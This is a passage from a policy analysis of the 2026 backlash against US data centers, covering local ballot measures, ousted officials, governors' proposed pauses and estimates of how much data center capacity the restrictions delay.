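Many conservative opponents object to the loss of rural land and to officials making deals without asking residents. In Hermantown, Minnesota, where Google wants to build a 1.7-million-square-foot data center, an 81-year-old Republican voter said the project was "being shoved down our throats" (MPR News, *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns*, 2026). Conservative media and activists have also broken with the president over data centers. In August, *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article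 in the hard-right magazine The New American, described data centers as a liability for Republicans.

Progressives more often emphasize electricity bills, climate and pollution. In the Pew survey, 66% of liberal Democrats thought data centers were bad for the environment, compared with 38% of other Democrats and 31% of Republicans. Black environmental groups campaigning against Elon Musk's data center in Memphis were among the earliest organized opponents. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects their campaign to a longer struggle over who lives with industrial pollution. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter, who canvassed in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time".

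Local groups usually form around one project and have no party line. Emma Richtman, who helped lead Stop the Hermantown Data Center, had no political ambitions before the project became public. Many Hermantown residents were less angry about the data center than about the two city officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements and could not discuss it for over a year. "I personally don't know if I'm for or against the data center," one lifelong resident told MPR News, before objecting to the lack of transparency.

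A moratorium suits these groups because it postpones their disagreements. They agree more easily on stopping a project than on the rules that should follow. A requirement for clean energy appeals to climate activists but may not interest a conservative farmer. A permanent ban protects neighbors but prevents landowners from selling to data center developers, which some defenders of property rights will dislike. Building trades unions, usually allied with Democrats, want the construction work.

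Party loyalty could still divide opponents of data centers. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a February POLITICO poll in which opinions shifted when the question linked a project to Trump. A governor's pause on data centers could produce a similar reaction among voters of the party opposing the governor.

### Where the parties differ

Candidates for governor in both parties wanted tighter rules on data centers. Barkin and colleagues examined the 20 major-party nominees in ten states where they expect a lot of data center construction in 2028. Nine nominees wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted to impose conditions. Each party's nominees were split about evenly between the two positions. In Ohio and Oregon, both nominees supported a pause.

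Developers can accommodate conditions much more easily than a pause. A company can meet conditions by redesigning its cooling system, paying for a substation or publishing its water use, and then build. During a pause, even a company with a good project has to wait for the state to resume approvals. The parties also disagree about details such as union labor and clean energy, but a nominee's position on a pause did not reliably indicate their party.

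The difference is clearer in national politics. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls Trump perhaps the only national politician to say positive things about data centers. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called in March for a national pause. Many Democrats and Republicans hold positions between Trump's and Sanders's, often closer to each other's than to either man's.

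### Local ballot measures

By August 11, eight local data center measures had qualified for the ballot in 2026, according to Ballotpedia (2026), a nonpartisan organization that tracks elections. The total reached 47 by the end of November 3. Voters decided six measures before November 3, and all six results favored limits on data centers. These included Monterey Park's ban and a Port Washington, Wisconsin, measure that requires voter approval for tax incentives.

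Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the 41 measures from November 3, which the table groups by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
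| Rezoning or approval for a particular site or project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Nonbinding question | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | All against data centers |
| Review requirement for large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Only the last result, in Harwood, North Dakota, favored data centers. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, so the results are better evidence about Ohio than about most other states. Nine measures had no legal force, and some of the partial bans apply only to large data centers.

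Some of the binding measures could change how developers negotiate, because a city council's support may no longer be enough. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires it for a data center on a former General Motors site if the project costs more than $450 million.

Reported totals differ partly because some cover the whole year. The figure of 46 out of 47 includes the six earlier votes as well as the 40 out of 41 on November 3. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) describes all 47 measures as moratoriums, but only three of the November measures were.

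About 77% of the 265,967 votes in Slade and colleagues' count favored restrictions, a higher share than in any of the national polls. This is expected because citizens had put more than half of the measures on the ballot, according to Mahoney, so most of these places already had organized opponents. The average measure also drew only a few thousand votes. The results are strong evidence of opinion in towns with a data center dispute but weaker evidence of opinion elsewhere.

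Three more local votes were due in December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centers, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

### Officials who lost their seats

The clearest electoral effects were in local races. In Independence, Missouri, 68% of voters voted to recall a councilman who had approved a data center, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* (2026).

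In Pine Island, Minnesota, a town of 4,000, Mark Lang, a corporate pilot who had never run for office, won two thirds of the vote against an interim mayor who supported a Google data center. In Hermantown, Richtman and another opponent of the city's Google project won council seats with 36% and 28% of the vote. They beat an incumbent who had voted to approve the project a week earlier.

Republican primary voters have also punished leaders of their own party. KSL's *Data center fallout upends Utah politics, ousting Senate president* (2026) reported that Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, lost a primary in June after a dispute over a data center in Box Elder County. Marchant (2026), in *After data center controversy*, reported that the Box Elder County Commission got two new members in November.

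New majorities on local boards can act quickly against data centers. In Lowndes County, Alabama, the county commission no longer has the 3–2 majority that approved the state's largest planned data center. The commission has since tabled its support for the project and fired its economic development board, according to *Lowndes County Commission tables support for Project Red Clay* (Everett, 2026). A new majority can withhold further help, but it may be unable to revoke approvals that already protect a developer.

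Not every attempt to remove an official succeeded, as the failed recall of Port Washington's mayor showed.

### Did data centers decide the midterms?

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. It treats an unexpected Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers mattered. But Democrats would still have had a House majority with 41 fewer seats, so a few such districts could not have decided control of the chamber.

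The most detailed evidence comes from Humans First, a conservative AI safety group that compared election results in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports the group's finding that counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of 27 races for governor or the Senate.

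Part of this gap may exist because many data centers are near growing cities, where voters may have been moving toward Democrats anyway. The group therefore also compared only counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. Those with proposed data centers shifted an extra 1.1 points after the researchers accounted for population, race, rural or urban status and past voting. Humans First cautions that even this association does not prove that data centers changed votes.

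A shift of this size matters only in close races. In a state where a fifth of voters live in counties with large data centers, an extra 2.2 points in those counties would move the statewide result by about 0.4 points. In the most Republican counties with large data centers, Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1% while Democratic totals did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home or skipped the race and that few switched parties.

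The county comparison could also underestimate the effect. Households with no data center nearby may pay higher capacity prices too and blame the president's party for them. Counties with and without data centers would then both shift against that party, and the difference between them would not include this shared shift.

National surveys differ on how much data centers matter to voters. A majority in the exit polls called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but only 3% in an NBC News poll shortly before the election named them as the country's most important issue. Both results could be true, since people can care about several issues and a plurality in the NBC poll put the cost of living first. Asking exit poll respondents about data centers by name will also produce a higher figure than making people choose one issue.

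Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republican opponents adopting the same position, which left little to gain from attacking them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the issue. The advertising data do not support the claim that data centers were a winning message everywhere.

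The UMass researchers argue that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt them. Their August poll shows widespread opposition but cannot show how many people voted because of it. There were also other good reasons to expect a Democratic victory. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) mentions high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Data centers may have made the victory larger, especially through electricity bills, but the national result probably did not depend on them.

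### Nine governors who support a pause

The governors' races may affect developers more than the change in Congress. After the election, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause on new data centers, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). The largest of these markets is Texas, where Gina Hinojosa takes office in January.

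In Ohio, Amy Acton proposed a "conditional moratorium" that would last until data centers use union labor, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy. She has not said whether she would impose it by executive order. Republicans kept both chambers of the Ohio legislature, so a law would need their support.

Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to halt all new data center construction, Thomas reports. Democrats will also hold three of the five seats on the state's Public Service Commission, which decides the terms on which Georgia Power serves data centers. Their majority may matter as much as the halt, because the commission can change those terms without waiting for the legislature.

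Thomas stresses that the candidates promised pauses and new rules, not bans. Projects already under construction are less exposed because the promises are about new construction. A pause that lasts until new laws pass has no clear end if governors and legislatures can't agree on the rules in 2027.

### What Washington can override

Trump's main order on the subject, Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, speeds up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, make federal land available and offer financial support to qualifying projects. These steps help developers who need a federal permit or want to build on federal land, but not those whose county has refused a rezoning, because local governments get their zoning power from the states.

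A second order, from December 2025, called for a federal law to override many state rules on AI. But it directed the president's advisers to leave state laws on data center infrastructure out of the proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. The exemption indicates that the administration, though it strongly supports the industry, was reluctant to interfere with local land use.

Congress has more power than the president to override local rules, because a federal law can displace them on business that crosses state lines. Congress has done so before. The Natural Gas Act lets federal regulators approve the route of an interstate pipeline over local objections. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which is milder, leaves the siting of cell towers to local governments but forbids them to ban wireless service altogether and requires them to give written reasons for a refusal.

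A similar law for data centers could prohibit total bans or set a deadline for decisions. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Murphy v. NCAA*, Congress could not order states or towns to repeal their moratoriums. It would have to regulate developers directly, for example by giving them a federal right to build if they met certain standards.

Developers can avoid some local zoning by building on federal land, but a data center there still needs electricity and water. It usually needs a state air permit as well, so a freeze like New York's could delay it. State authority also limits federal power over the grid, which is one reason federal regulators rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers in October.

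Trump has also tried persuasion. In August, a month after New York's freeze, he attributed the industry's difficulties to a "public relations" problem, Kyrylenko reported. The hyperscalers promised at the White House to protect consumers from higher prices, but Particle.news reported that the promise was nonbinding.

### Proposals for a national moratorium

In March, Sanders called for a national pause and said he would introduce legislation to impose one. Slade and colleagues, who work for the progressive media organization More Perfect Union, report that candidates who backed national or statewide moratoriums won at every level of government in November, but they do not say how many such candidates lost.

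The best argument for a national moratorium is that it would stop developers from moving a rejected project to the next county or state. It would also give Congress time to decide who pays for new power plants and transmission lines. The main disadvantage is that it would treat every site alike, delaying a well-planned campus in a county that wants the tax revenue as well as one that threatens a town's water supply.

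A federal moratorium has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if all members vote. Democrats have about 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House. A law overriding local zoning would also be hard to pass, because Republicans would need many Democratic votes. Narrower bills on electricity costs have a better chance, because both parties say they want to protect households.

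### The national-security argument

Supporters of rapid construction argue that delays help China. In *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech’s AI Data Center Boom*, an opinion article on a conservative website, Eastman (2026) suggests that China may have been the biggest winner on November 3. The reasoning is that the most capable AI systems, which matter for intelligence, cyberdefense and weapons, need enormous computing power. If American companies cannot build enough data centers at home, they may lose their lead or build abroad, where the US government has less control.

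The argument that local restrictions harm national security is strongest when applied to all the restrictions together. A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and loses some tax revenue, but any loss to national security is spread across the whole country. Each town may therefore have good reason to refuse, even if hundreds of refusals would leave the country worse off.

Critics can reply that most local moratoriums have stopped little or no construction, and that developers can often build elsewhere in the United States. Shortages of power plants and grid equipment would slow the industry even without moratoriums. The argument that developers can build elsewhere is weaker for long freezes in states such as Texas, because few other states have as much land and planned capacity. Critics can also argue that it is unfair to make a town accept higher bills or polluted air for the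 sake of national defense when the whole country benefits from the data center next to it.

The argument may also fail to persuade voters. In the Annenberg survey, the share of people who expected AI to harm the United States in its competition with China was 38 points higher than the share who expected it to help.

Compensation could address the fairness objection. On October 21, Trump suggested that companies pay a "dividend" to communities or individual residents near data centers. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes an October poll of 2,500 registered voters in which a majority said no one-time payment would be enough for them to accept a data center nearby. Among the rest, the median amount wanted was about $10,000.

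Developers could easily afford that. Paying $10,000 to each of 5,000 residents would cost $50 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of a 1 GW site. Some people who reject a hypothetical payment might accept a real one, especially if it came with enforceable limits on noise and water use. But to win a local referendum, a developer would have to persuade many people who say no payment would change their minds.

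## How much data center capacity the restrictions delay

Local moratoriums had probably delayed only 2 or 3 GW of US data center capacity by October 2026, compared with the 38 GW that analysts expect to open in 2027. State pauses could delay several times as much, mainly in 2028. The far larger figures often given in news reports usually cover canceled projects that might never have opened anyway, or everything developers plan to build in a state.

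### An audit of each project

The lowest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, whose researchers track construction through satellite images and local filings. In September, they expected delays for 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in places with local restrictions, according to Barkin and colleagues. By mid-October, the estimate had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, with the 2.3 GW all at three projects, Tom's Hardware reported. The October estimate does not include the freeze on environmental permits in Texas.

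The analysts expect a restriction to delay a project only if three things are true:

- the restriction covers the site
- the project still needs the approval that officials have paused
- the developer needs that approval before the pause ends.

Many restrictions delay little or no capacity because they cover no serious project. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the example of four Indiana counties with moratoriums, none of which had a data center or anything beyond an early-stage proposal. Even the statewide ban that Maine's governor vetoed would have affected less than 5 MW of planned capacity. According to Data Center Watch, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June in response to Google's project in Hermantown, but the moratorium doesn't affect that project because Hermantown is across the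 state line.

Other projects are in restricted areas but don't meet the second or third condition for being delayed. Barkin and colleagues found that most of the capacity in these areas either already had legal protection or would not need the paused approval until later.

### Three projects under one pause

Suppose that the hypothetical Birch County stops approving rezonings and conditional use permits for data centers from September 1, 2026, to September 1, 2027. Three developers plan to build there.

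| Project | Size | Approval still needed | When the developer needs it | Wait caused by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 600 MW | None from the county board | Permit granted in May 2026 | None |
| Quarry Road | 900 MW | Rezoning | May 2028, after a grid study | None |
| Mill Creek | 300 MW | Conditional use permit | November 2026 | 10 months |

The moratorium covers all three sites but delays only Mill Creek, so an audit would find that 300 MW out of 1,800 MW is delayed, or about 17%.

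But Mill Creek may open less than ten months late. Suppose construction takes 18 months and the utility cannot supply power until October 2028. Without the moratorium, the buildings would be ready in May 2028 but could not open until October. With it, they would be ready in March 2029, so the ten-month delay to the permit would delay the opening by only five months.

The answer also depends on the moratorium ending on time. If Birch County extends it by a year, Quarry Road has to wait from May to September 2028, and the delayed capacity rises to 1,200 MW. Local governments have extended moratoriums about three times as often as they have ended them, so an estimate based on current end dates is probably too low. If the county follows the moratorium with a ban, as Montgomery County, Maryland, in effect did for large data centers, neither project can go ahead there.

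### What the audit can miss

SemiAnalysis leaves low-probability projects out of its construction timelines, so its estimate of delayed capacity does not change when a moratorium ends a speculative proposal. This makes sense for a forecast of how much capacity will open, but it makes the audit a poor measure of how many proposals residents have defeated. The audit also cannot count projects that a moratorium deterred developers from proposing.

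Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A project that loses a rezoning vote in 2026 might not have opened until 2030 even if approved, so losing it would not change a capacity forecast for 2027 or 2028. Local opposition could therefore affect capacity at the end of the decade more than the audit suggests.

The estimate also depends on just three delayed projects, which average almost 800 MW each, so a mistake about one of them could change the total by about a third. Outsiders cannot easily check for such mistakes because SemiAnalysis sells its project data to subscribers. Still, its method is the only one here that estimates how much construction the local restrictions themselves will delay.

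### Counts of blocked and canceled projects

Other researchers start with local disputes and count the projects affected. Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the first quarter, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 such projects worth about $130 billion, the most in any quarter on record.

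Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only cancellations. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) values them at $64 billion. Heatmap counted 25 cancelled projects in 2025, with at least 4.7 GW of capacity, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Fortune (2026) reports that there were six cancellations in 2024 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026.

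The totals differ partly because delays are much more common than cancellations. For 2025, Data Center Watch counted 48 blocked or stalled projects, almost twice the number of cancellations Heatmap counted. A project delayed a few months by a postponed hearing can count the same as one that a council permanently rejects. A delayed project that the council later rejects could also appear in two quarterly totals.

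Few of these cases clearly resulted from a ban. Of the 16 cancellations Relae counted, seven followed formal denials, five were withdrawals by the developer and four followed zoning bans. A council can deny a rezoning without a moratorium, so the counts are better evidence of the strength of local opposition than of the effect of moratoriums. SemiAnalysis set out to measure only the restrictions, which explains much of its apparent conflict with these counts.

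According to TechSpot, the 45 projects from the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Because Data Center Watch looks for opposition, it is more likely to notice projects that have already provoked it, so this share can't be applied to all new data centers.

Some opposed projects still go ahead. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. Knuhtsen and colleagues have also seen developers withdraw a proposal before a vote and submit a modified one in a friendlier place. In those cases, a local cancellation may only delay the project for the country as a whole.

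### Speculative proposals

A developer can announce a data center of several gigawatts with no tenant, financing or grid connection. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus that was to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images. If local opponents defeated a proposal like this, it would add 5 GW to a count of canceled capacity, even if the campus would never have been built. That is more than twice what SemiAnalysis expects all local restrictions to delay.

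The same problem affects requests for grid connections. In April 2026, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, and SemiAnalysis classed 311 GW of data center demand there as "phantom". The firm considers a project more credible once it has at least two of the following: land, a defined power source and approved permits.

Cancellations usually come before that point, while developers are buying land or seeking zoning approval, according to Uptime Institute (2026), an advisory organization for data center operators. In the cases it examined from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. One was a proposal in Greenleaf, Wisconsin, that the developer Cloverleaf abandoned after residents and local officials said they opposed it.

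Heatmap's review suggests that about 40% of data centers facing sustained local opposition are eventually canceled, according to Gizmodo. However, Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that only about 10% of current projects would ever be completed. If Freed is even roughly right, many of the canceled projects would have failed without any opposition. Researchers would need to compare the failure rate of opposed projects with that of similar unopposed ones to find out how many data centers opposition prevents, and none of these counts includes that comparison.

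### Why the dollar values are hard to compare

The announced value of a data center may or may not include the servers, which can cost much more than the buildings. For example, Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Cloudburst's planned 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, as a project of more than $10 billion. AI data centers usually cost $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so the finished campus would cost $42 billion to $72 billion. The $10 billion figure probably excludes most of the computing equipment.

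This makes it nearly impossible to convert dollars into gigawatts. Relae's $64 billion would represent 1.1 to 1.8 GW if the announced values included servers, but as much as 7.7 GW at Cloudburst's ratio of dollars to gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the capacity that local restrictions delay is higher than 1.8 GW but less than a third of 7.7 GW.

A few large proposals can also dominate a quarter's total. The projects in Relae's count average $4 billion, and those in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count average $1.5 billion. Data Center Watch's total for that quarter was lower than the $98 billion it reported for the same quarter of 2025, even though many more places had restrictions a year later. Dollar values are therefore a poor measure of whether opposition is growing. The number of canceled projects, which has clearly risen, is a better one.

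The subheading of Johnson's article mistakenly gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million. The figure must be $271 billion, since the third quarter of 2026 alone accounted for $64 billion.

### A delay with several causes

Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows that it can be hard to tell whether opposition caused a delay. Its developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned two gas power systems. Each was supposed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a stricter review. State regulators found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

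In March 2026, the regulators postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to change its application. Oracle then withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May, after the pipeline company failed to get a historic-preservation approval in time. Oracle had told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

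Opponents slowed several of these steps, so Data Center Watch could reasonably count Project Jupiter as delayed by opposition. But the developer's permit strategy and the missing pipeline also caused much of the delay, and a local moratorium played no part. An audit limited to moratoriums would therefore miss this delay, and a count that assigns one cause to each project would not show that it had several.

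### What the firms sell

All of these figures help promote something, though the firms' incentives differ. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts and research to investors, chip companies and AI infrastructure builders. Its customers include large technology, energy and industrial companies, many of which profit from construction. They may like an optimistic forecast, but they can lose money if it misses delays. The firm has sometimes warned about late projects, such as Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, before the companies involved admitted the extent of the delays.

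Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It sells a slide presentation for general readers and a longer report with data on each project. Its report on the second quarter of 2025 cost $2,500. The most likely buyers of the longer report are developers and investors who want to avoid political risk, and they have more reason to buy it when that risk looks large.

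Relae sells climate services to companies. Under the name Carbon Direct, it published *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a guide to siting risk that is most useful to businesses that build or rent data centers. Cleanview, which tracks planned capacity by state, sells subscriptions to its data on data centers, renewable energy and on-site gas plants.

These interests are a reason to check how SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch define what they measure, but they don't justify dismissing the numbers, which could both be accurate under their own definitions.

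### Why 2028 is more exposed than 2027

Most of the data centers due in 2027 are too far along for new restrictions to stop. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW to open that year in the 20 largest state markets and report that about three quarters of it was under construction by November 2026. Developers had not yet started building the remaining capacity, roughly 8 GW.

Some investors doubt that the industry can build so quickly. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed that only about 25 GW would open worldwide in 2027, against the 43 GW that SemiAnalysis was then forecasting. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, replied with satellite images of 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction, which alone are due to add more than 24 GW in 2027. Hundreds of smaller sites are also well advanced. SemiAnalysis now expects more than 50 GW worldwide.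 Even if that proves too high, Gerstner's figure is probably too low unless many campuses under construction run late.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028, most of it at sites where construction has not started. These projects still need permits and power, so a pause can delay them. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the forecast, or about 18 GW. The state's permit freeze was probably short enough for many developers to absorb, but the grid pause continues and a new freeze is possible in January.

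Suppose a longer pause delayed every Texas data center scheduled for 2028 by six months. If the openings were spread evenly over the year, half would move into 2029. That would remove about 9 GW from the 2028 forecast, about four times the delayed capacity SemiAnalysis attributes to all local restrictions. The real effect would be smaller because some projects already have approvals or have time to spare.

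Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated how much 2028 capacity was in states where a pause might follow. The total was about 30 GW if every candidate who proposed a pause won, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidates won. Most of the 5.7 GW was in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees supported a pause. Hinojosa's victory in Texas put the outcome much closer to the higher figure, since Texas and the 5.7 GW together come to about 24 GW. These totals are for capacity that might be delayed, and the analysts did not predict that all of it would be.

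Forecasts for 2028 are uncertain. In April, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) estimated that the world would add just over 100 GW in five years, out of more than 200 GW announced. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add well over half as much as that 100 GW in 2028 alone. If TechInsights is closer to the truth, much of the 62.2 GW will fail to open on time whether or not governors pause projects.

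### Planned capacity in states with a pause

Thomas, using Cleanview's project tracker, found 158.6 GW of planned capacity, the largest figure in the debate, in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. That is 41% of the national pipeline, which implies a total of almost 390 GW. Texas has 88.4 GW of the 158.6 GW. Another 69.2 GW is in states where the winning candidate wants to change tax breaks or other rules but does not support a pause.

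A pause would delay a planned data center only if its developer was really going to build it, still needed a state approval, and needed that approval while the pause lasted. Many planned projects would not meet the first condition. If only a tenth are completed, as Freed expects, the 158.6 GW would shrink to about 16 GW before accounting for permits or dates. Thomas does not claim that the pauses will delay all 158.6 GW, but a headline about 41% of planned data centers can easily give that impression.

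Opening dates reduce the number further. Texas's 88.4 GW is nearly five times what SemiAnalysis expects to open there in 2028, so developers must plan to open much of it later or may never build it. A one-year pause might not affect a campus that needs its permits in 2029. Some of the governors may also lack the power to impose a pause without their legislatures, as in Ohio, where developers have announced 21.9 GW that is not yet under construction.

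BloombergNEF's estimate that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW also needs caution, because an approval that arrives four months late does not delay a campus that will wait two years for a transmission line. The 158.6 GW figure is still useful because it shows where state policy matters most. A rule in Texas could affect far more construction than hundreds of moratoriums in counties without a serious proposal.

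### Grid queues, equipment and chips

Data centers were running late before most of the local restrictions existed. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due that year, with a total demand of 16 GW, and expected delays at 30 to 50% of them. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes. Some news outlets later turned the forecast into a claim that half of the year's US data centers were delayed or canceled.

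That version was too pessimistic. Sightline estimated that about 5 GW was under construction for 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found more than that at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Sightline itself expected a record year, and its analyst Olivia Wang said 2026 additions were on track to surpass those of 2025, when nearly 6 GW opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

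The physical shortages are real, however. A new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Some transformer parts take three to five years to arrive, and large manufacturers such as GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. Construction can also run late. In New Jersey, a developer planned to finish the first 50 MW of a campus for the AI cloud company Nebius in four months, but late deliveries and slow installation extended the schedule to ten or eleven months.

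Equipment shortages also limit how much a local moratorium can change total national capacity. If a restriction stops a project that has already ordered transformers, the manufacturer can sell them to the next developer in the queue, whose data center may then open sooner. Stopping a speculative project frees no equipment because its developer had ordered none.

Chips could become the main limit on computing capacity in 2027 or 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that the supply of processors and memory may fall behind the supply of buildings and power. Some finished data centers would then have to wait for servers, so a short delay in construction would reduce computing capacity only slightly. If chips remain plentiful, the same delay would reduce it much more.

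The grid shortage may allow state restrictions to delay more data centers. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028 because grid capacity is growing too slowly. A state freeze on air permits for these plants could therefore delay many projects that are no longer waiting for a grid connection, including some in towns that welcome them.

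## How developers have responded

Developers have responded to local opposition by moving projects, building their own power plants, offering communities money and better terms, and going to court. Building a private power plant can let a developer avoid a long wait for a grid connection, but it does not change a site's zoning. Better terms probably helped developers win approval in St. Louis and nearby Ferguson, Missouri. There is much less evidence that such offers have won over residents.

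### Moving a project

A developer who loses in one county can try another, but many contested projects end instead. About 71% of contested proposals in Michigan and 56% in Indiana failed, according to Heatmap figures that Stan reported in August. Some of these projects may have reappeared elsewhere, which a count of cancellations would not show. The main drawback of moving is delay, because zoning applications and grid studies apply to one location and have to be redone.

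Some developers have switched to a nearby jurisdiction. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned complex of up to ten data centers on 290 acres. The refusal led the developer to give up water-based cooling, but the project continued on the same site, which is under Pima County's jurisdiction. The developer's agreement with the county requires air cooling, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local governments. xAI moved only part of a project, putting the turbines for a Memphis data center across the state line in Mississippi.

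Critics of moratoriums warn that companies will build abroad, but these moves covered only short distances.

### Building a private power plant

Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop* on August 7 that Amazon has bought a site in Pecos County, West Texas, for an AI campus with its own gas plant. The plant's permits allow 35 turbines with a combined maximum of 7.65 GW and list an expected output of 5 GW, as much as 4 million households use. Much of the difference is probably spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, which the campus needs because it has no grid connection.

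Because the campus is off the grid, it does not need ERCOT's approval to open, but its turbines need an air permit. The plant's developer, Pacifico Energy, applied for one in August 2025 and received it in January 2026, far quicker than waiting several years for new transmission lines. The plan predates Governor Abbott's August pause, so it was a response to slow grid connections in general. Amazon filed construction plans for the first three buildings the same week Abbott stopped grid approvals.

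Amazon says the plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families". This is reasonable while the campus stays off the grid, apart from any effect on gas prices. But Amazon wants to connect the campus later, which will require the approval it has avoided so far.

The main harm to the public is pollution. Webb (2026) reports in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* that the permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide and that the plant may become the country's largest single source of greenhouse gases. Thomas notes that companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow. Amazon says it still aims for net-zero emissions by 2040.

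Many other developers are making the same exchange. Thomas counts nearly 60 on-site gas projects announced since the start of 2025, totaling 90 GW, though some will never be built. Microsoft and Chevron plan a 2 GW off-grid plant about 30 miles west of Amazon's site. A 9.2 GW plant involving the investment company SoftBank is planned in Ohio, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers*.

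Air permits have been easy to get in Texas. Regulators let data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026). Amazon's plant already had its air permit before the September permit freeze, which could have delayed a developer still waiting for one.

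Generating power on-site also does little to help developers get around a local moratorium, because in most states the board that rejects a data center can reject its power plant too. Texas is an exception, since its counties have little authority to refuse a gas plant.

### Community-benefit agreements

A community-benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises to provide a community with money or jobs, or to limit a project's effects. According to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026), courts can enforce these agreements like other contracts, but a city must avoid terms that could lead to a takings claim.

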